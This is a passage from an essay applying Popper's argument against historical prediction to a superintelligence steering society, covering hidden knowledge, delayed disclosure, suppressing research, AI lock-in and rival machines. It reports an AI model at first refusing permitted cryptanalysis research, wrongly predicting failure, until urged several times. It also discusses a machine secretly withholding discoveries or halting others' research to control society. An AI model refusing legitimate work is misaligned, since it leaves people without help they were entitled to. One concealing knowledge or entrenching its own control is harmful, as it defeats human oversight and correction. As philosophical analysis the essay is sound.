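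Something like this happened to the United States Forest Service, which from 1935 required firefighters to control every forest fire by ten o'clock the next morning. This was close to ideal feedback control, with a fixed target, lookouts who reported fires quickly, and crews who could usually reach a fire while it was small. But ecologists learned that many western forests need frequent small fires to clear dead wood, and that putting them all out leaves fuel for much larger ones. The service dropped the rule in the 1970s. Better forecasts of where fires would start would only have helped the service pursue the wrong aim more efficiently.

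The philosopher Isaiah Berlin wrote that where people agree on ends, only technical questions remain, which "experts or machines" can settle. In *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, Cornelissen (2014) opens a chapter on Popper with this remark and argues that Popper's idea of reason covers the choice of means but not of ends. Cornelissen thinks the line between piecemeal and utopian planning is hard to maintain without an account of how people should choose ends.

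Popper wanted governments to fight definite evils, such as poverty and disease, instead of pursuing happiness, partly because people agree more easily about misery. This is useful advice for anyone who has to steer a society without foreseeing what people will learn, because new knowledge seldom changes people's view that something like hunger is bad. New knowledge does, however, add to the list of evils people think should be fought. Before surgeons began using ether in 1846, people accepted the agony of an operation as unavoidable, but afterwards they could blame a hospital for it.

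A superintelligence that aimed, as Popper did, to reduce the worst social evils would have to keep asking people what those evils were. One that aimed at a finished picture of the good society would have no reason to ask, and would treat people's new ideas about how to live as disturbances to correct.

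## Four cases of a superintelligence steering a society

How far Popper's argument limits a superintelligence that steers a society depends on whether the machine keeps its knowledge to itself, uses its own discoveries, stops anyone from making new ones, or has equally capable rivals.

### It knows what people will discover and stays silent

Suppose a machine already knows everything that people will discover in the next twenty years, and tells nobody. Statement 1 of Popper's argument still holds, because those discoveries will change history. Statement 2, that no method can predict the growth of knowledge, is false for this machine, because everything that will be added to K_S in that time is already in K_F, in the notation of the teacher and her class. So statement 3, that nobody can predict history, doesn't follow for the machine, though it still follows for everyone else.

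The machine would also have to predict when people will make each discovery. Even a reader who had understood Mendel in 1890 could hardly have known that botanists would rediscover his laws in 1900 rather than 1930. The date can matter as much as the content, since a vaccine is far more useful a year before an epidemic than a year after it.

It would also have to foresee people's mistakes, because people often accept false claims and act on them. In March 1989 two chemists in Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Laboratories around the world spent months trying to repeat the experiment, and the state legislature voted $5 million for research. A machine with perfect knowledge of physics could have predicted that the research would fail, but it would also have needed to know a good deal about chemists and legislators to predict that Utah would pay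 for it.

Steering makes forecasting harder, because the machine's actions affect which discoveries people make. If it persuades a government to move research money from physics to medicine, some discoveries will come sooner and others later or never. The machine therefore has to forecast what people would discover after each action it might take, including the actions it rejects.

A superintelligence's actions can also reveal what it knows, as the grain reserve's early buying does. To escape Popper's argument as fully as possible, it would have to keep its knowledge secret and steer only by measures that someone without that knowledge might have chosen. This rules out much of what a superintelligence would be useful for. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, and a machine that knew a cure and kept it secret could do little more about the disease than hand out mosquito nets.

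### It uses its own discoveries

Suppose now that the machine goes on making discoveries, and that it uses them or shares them. Some invented numbers show what this does to its foresight. Say people will make 100 discoveries in the next ten years, and the machine already knows 95 of them. It foresees 95 per cent of the discoveries that will shape the period. But if it adds 1,000 of its own, it can't foresee the content of any of these, or it would already have made them. It then foresees only

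95 / 1,100 ≈ 9 per cent.

The machine is no worse at predicting people than before. But if it made 10,000 discoveries of its own, the share of discoveries it could foresee would fall below 1 per cent, so it can foresee less of the future as it becomes more inventive.

Statement 2 holds here too, because the limit on self-prediction applies to everything the machine invents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper objected to large-scale planning partly because planners have to plan for knowledge they don't yet have. A superintelligence that keeps inventing things has the same problem and causes most of it.

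People would find the future even harder to predict, since they would not know their own future discoveries or the machine's. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* draws a similar lesson from novels by Iain M. Banks and a story by Bruce Sterling. It argues that anyone who imagines life among superior AIs has to doubt our ability to understand our own history even more than Popper did.

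In July 2026, a machine's discovery changed people's plans on a small scale. HAWK is a method for making digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. A team that included Leiden University researchers designed it to resist attacks by future quantum computers (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two years of expert review.

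Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. A researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography gave it occasional guidance. HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid could use it in an attack, but they didn't know whether finding one was feasible. The model found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

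Anthropic published the attack on 28 July. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). They had known about the attack since June, but everyone else learned of it only a day before losing a plausible future standard.

In the spring, cryptographers could have named the question whose answer might break HAWK, since it arose from the earlier proof. Without knowing the symmetry, they could only have estimated the odds that someone would find it. The same was true of the model until it found the symmetry.

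On the same day, Anthropic published a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blogger's assessment, calls the two results very different in quality. The AES result includes a machine's forecast about its own research. The model at first refused to work on the problem because it predicted that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. After a researcher urged it on several times, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best one known. The model had made a bad forecast of whether a discovery would occur, and Popper's argument doesn't show that such errors are unavoidable. A model with a better estimate of its own abilities might have judged its chances accurately, though it still couldn't have described the attack in advance.

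### Whether broad outcomes stay predictable

HAWK's withdrawal didn't end the search for new signature standards, because the institute had other candidates. Reviewers look for flaws so that weak candidates drop out. Someone who had forecast "the institute will approve a signature method that resists quantum computers" would have had little reason to revise the forecast. This suggests a serious objection to the 9 per cent figure. It counts discoveries, but the relevant number is how many of them change the outcome the machine is steering toward.

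The earlier arithmetic about unlisted discoveries can show how much difference this makes, again with invented numbers. The machine fails to foresee 1,005 discoveries, its own 1,000 and five of the people's. Suppose each has one chance in a thousand of upsetting a particular forecast. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁵ ≈ 0.63.

If the forecast gave the outcome a 0.9 chance leaving these surprises aside, the true chance could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.96. But if the outcome is so robust that each discovery has only one chance in 100,000 of upsetting it, the chance that any of them does so falls from 0.63 to 0.01, and the forecast is hardly affected.

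A machine that steers can narrow the range of 0.33 to 0.96, because it partly controls how its discoveries affect the outcome. The range is that wide because it allows for surprises that prevent the outcome. If the machine wants the outcome and uses its discoveries only in ways that favour it, those discoveries can't lower the chance. Only the people's five surprises can, and they have hardly any effect, so the range shrinks to between about 0.90 and 0.96. The machine still foresees only 9 per cent of the discoveries, but it has a good forecast of the result.

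In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good gave a general reason to expect this. He proved that a rational decision-maker can't expect to lose by looking at free information before choosing, since at worst the choice stays the same. A machine can therefore expect its future discoveries to help it on average, without knowing what they are.

Good's result covers information that only the decision-maker has. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that information can do harm when everybody has it. Suppose one house in a hundred will burn down next year and nobody knows which, so all the owners buy insurance. If a machine publishes the address and nobody can prevent the fire, insurers will refuse to cover that house and the other owners will stop buying insurance. The family in that house will then lose it without the insurance payout they would otherwise have received. A machine that shares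 its discoveries therefore has less control over their effects than one that uses them privately.

A superintelligence may also misjudge the effects of its steering. Around 1930 the American chemist Thomas Midgley developed chlorofluorocarbons as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases then used in refrigerators. In 1974 two chemists worked out that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer. Midgley couldn't have allowed for chemistry that nobody knew. A superintelligence would know more chemistry, but its mistakes would also come from things it hadn't yet discovered.

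So the objection succeeds for outcomes that the machine pursues, keeps pursuing and can protect, but it doesn't help much with other outcomes. A machine that aims to keep children alive could be confident that few will die in 2060, yet be unable to predict what jobs the survivors will have.

### Choosing when to make or release a discovery

A superintelligence could also control when its discoveries affect society. Anthropic knew about the HAWK attack for weeks before the public did, and during those weeks it could foresee something about the standards process that outsiders couldn't. If a superintelligence deliberately waits ten years before using or disclosing each discovery, it always knows every discovery of its own that will affect the next ten years. Popper's argument then limits its forecasts of its own influence only beyond ten years.

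Drug companies already have something like this delay, because trials take years. A company can list the drugs it might sell in 2032, since any drug on sale then is probably in testing now.

However, the delay can do great harm. If the machine finds a drug that would save 100,000 lives a year and withholds it for ten years, a million people die in the meantime. The machine also can't act on a discovery while withholding it, because then the discovery would affect the society at once. And someone else may find it and publish first, as OpenAI and Anthropic must both have feared when they had proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

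The machine may also learn something that upsets its own forecast. Suppose that in the third year it finds that one of the discoveries it plans to release would let a small group make a deadly virus. If it cancels the release, its ten-year forecast was wrong. It could keep the forecast true by committing itself to the schedule, but then it would release something it knew to be dangerous. A planner that cares more about results than about its forecasting record would cancel.

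The superintelligence could instead choose when to investigate a question. If it decides to leave a question alone until 2040, it can be fairly sure of not finding the answer before then. But it would have to avoid every line of research that might answer the question by accident, and accidental discoveries are common. Louis Pasteur was studying chicken cholera when he gave some birds a weakened culture by mistake, and they turned out to be immune to the full-strength one. That led him toward a class of vaccines.

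### It stops knowledge from growing

To make a society predictable, a superintelligence could prevent discoveries altogether. Popper described how someone might do this when he was trying to find out what progress depends on. The philosophers Auguste Comte and John Stuart Mill thought that the human mind naturally tends towards progress. Popper replied that people also tend to be forgetful, lazy and dogmatic, as *Situational logic in The Poverty of Historicism* (2010) recounts. In a passage quoted in *Popper's Institutional Turn* (2017), he imagines stopping progress by closing or controlling laboratories, journals, conferences and universities, then suppressing books and printing, and finally writing and speech.

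Popper's informal argument depends on knowledge growing, so it doesn't apply to a society where that growth has stopped. Statement 1 would still be true of the past, but it would give no reason to doubt a forecast. Statement 2 would be trivially false, because anyone could predict that people will learn nothing new.

Something close to this has happened. Early humans made much the same stone handaxes for more than a million years. A forecaster in the middle of that period could have predicted the tools of a hundred thousand years later by looking at the ones around him.

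But Popper's conditions for long-range prophecy included isolation, and stopping discoveries within a society doesn't isolate it from those made elsewhere. In 1948 the Soviet government banned genetics in favour of the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, and Soviet biologists were cut off from the subject for some fifteen years. During the ban, in 1953, James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in Cambridge. To make one country's history predictable, a superintelligence would have to stop research everywhere, or at least keep the results out.

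It would also have to stop nearly all research. A censor trying to prevent vaccines would have had no reason to close a laboratory studying a chicken disease, though such work led to new vaccines. A censor can safely allow some research only if it already knows where that research will lead, as the silent machine does.

If a society shut every laboratory, natural events would still surprise it, and it would be less able to deal with them. Bacteria, for example, would still evolve resistance to antibiotics. Without new antibiotics, the existing ones would gradually stop working, so a forecaster could probably predict rising deaths but do little to prevent them.

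The machine must also account for its own learning. Towards the end of *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper warned that an attempt to control people completely only subjects society to the whims of a few, or even of one. If the machine rules and keeps learning, the society's future depends on what the machine will learn, which it can't foresee. To make history fully predictable, it would have to stop everyone else's discoveries and either stop making its own or never act on them.

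### Lasting lock-in

Writers on the long-term future discuss a related possibility called lock-in. *What is lock-in?* collects definitions of it. Stafforini and Vandermerwe call a property of the world locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel's definition relies on Nick Bostrom's idea of a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. By this definition, if that agency is an AI as capable as people and its values never change, those values are locked in.

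In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could keep an institution faithful to its original goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. Human institutions drift because their leaders die and the successors want something else. An AI system needn't die, and it can store its goals as digital data in many copies. If each of three copies has a 1 per cent chance of an error in a given place, and the system always follows the majority, the chance of a wrong reading is about

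3 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0003,

and adding copies soon makes it negligible. The institution could also check its newer AI systems against the older ones, and could scatter copies so widely that no single disaster destroyed them all. It would still need enough power to put down any rebellion.

The copying argument is the strongest part, because engineers already do this kind of thing. It is much less certain that anybody could put the intended goals into the first copy, or that a single institution would gain so much power. *Weak point in “most important century”*, a follow-up to a series of essays on AI by the same author, names lock-in as a weak point in the series' case and calls the main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". According to the follow-up, lock-in matters because it would let events in this century affect life in predictable ways for a very long time.

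A machine with locked-in values could keep inventing better ways to pursue them. We could predict its distant future as we can predict a chess game against Kasparov, knowing who will probably win but not the moves. Historicists could write down the course of history in advance only if the machine also stopped knowledge from growing.

Stopping discovery would cost all the things people would have discovered, and it would also cost them a way of correcting mistakes. Popper held that science advances through "the free competition of thought", in which competing hypotheses need advocates, a jury and even a public. Suppose, to invent some more numbers, that a fifth of a machine's policies rest on errors, and that critics find and remove a tenth of the remaining errors each year. After twenty years the share is

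0.2 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.024,

or about one policy in forty. If nobody may criticise the machine, and it learns nothing itself, it stays at one in five.

People would also lose some choices, because they couldn't choose a way of life that nobody had been allowed to think of. They might not notice the loss, just as most people in 1800 probably didn't miss recorded music.

Some stability is still worth having, because people can't take back what they have learned. Publishing the recipe for a deadly virus is as irreversible as releasing cane toads, so it calls for much more confidence than a reversible measure does. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments that joined DNA from different species. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the next year to discuss the risks, and most of the work resumed under safety rules. The pause was narrow and temporary, and the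 people who agreed to it could argue about when to end it.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a broader case in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He fears that one set of values might become permanent before people have worked out which are best. To prevent this, he thinks a society may have to lock in some institutions, such as protections for free speech and the right to leave. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish its basic democratic principles.

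Popper would probably have agreed, since he thought that progress depends on institutions that protect freedom of thought, and that the law must protect those institutions. This sort of stability makes history harder to predict, because it preserves the places where people come up with new ideas. A machine could forecast that the universities will still exist in 2100, but it could infer very little from that about what people in them will be thinking.

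### Several superintelligences

Suppose instead that several machines of about equal ability are each trying to steer the same society. Statement 2 limits each machine's forecasts of its rivals as well as of itself, because none has the head start that the teacher has over her class. If one machine is a month ahead of a rival in some field, it may know what the rival will find in the next month, but not what the rival will find next year.

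Wolpert proved that at most one such machine could be certain of predicting all the rest. He says this would hold even if they could send signals faster than light. For imperfect forecasts, he gives a result about the product of two devices' chances of error, which he likens to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The case of Bob and Alice is a simple example of how one forecaster's errors can depend on another's. If Alice is right 70 per cent of the time, Bob is right 30 per cent of the time, so they can't both improve.

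Real conflicts often have this form. A smuggler chooses between two ports, and a customs officer with one boat chooses which to watch. If the ports are equally good for smuggling, the smuggler does best to toss a coin. The officer could then know everything about the smuggler's habits and still be wrong half the time. Superintelligences that wanted to surprise one another could toss coins too, and greater intelligence wouldn't help a rival guess the result.

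Equals can also make themselves predictable on purpose. Suppose two programs would each gain by cheating the other, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. If each tries to simulate the other before deciding, each simulation has to include the other's simulation, and neither finishes. Computer scientists have avoided this by giving each program the instruction "keep the agreement if the other program's text is identical to mine, and otherwise don't". Each program can then predict what the other will do by quickly comparing the two texts. The method fails if a single character differs, and each side has to be sure that the text it reads belongs to the program actually in charge. But it shows that Wolpert's theorem doesn't stop rivals from foreseeing particular decisions when both want them foreseen.

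Rivalry also weakens the argument from chess. Two superintelligences that want opposite things can't both be right to expect a 70 per cent chance of success. To estimate its chances, each would need to know how strong its rival was, including what its rival was about to invent. If one defeated the others, or they all merged, they would become Riedel's single agency, which would have no rivals to predict but would still have to predict itself.

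Rivals still agree on some things. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed that the world eradicate smallpox, and it gave huge quantities of vaccine. An American doctor, Donald Henderson, ran the World Health Organization's campaign, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. A forecaster in 1967 probably could not have predicted which superpower would have more influence in Africa ten years later, but she had good reason to think that neither would try to stop the eradication of smallpox.
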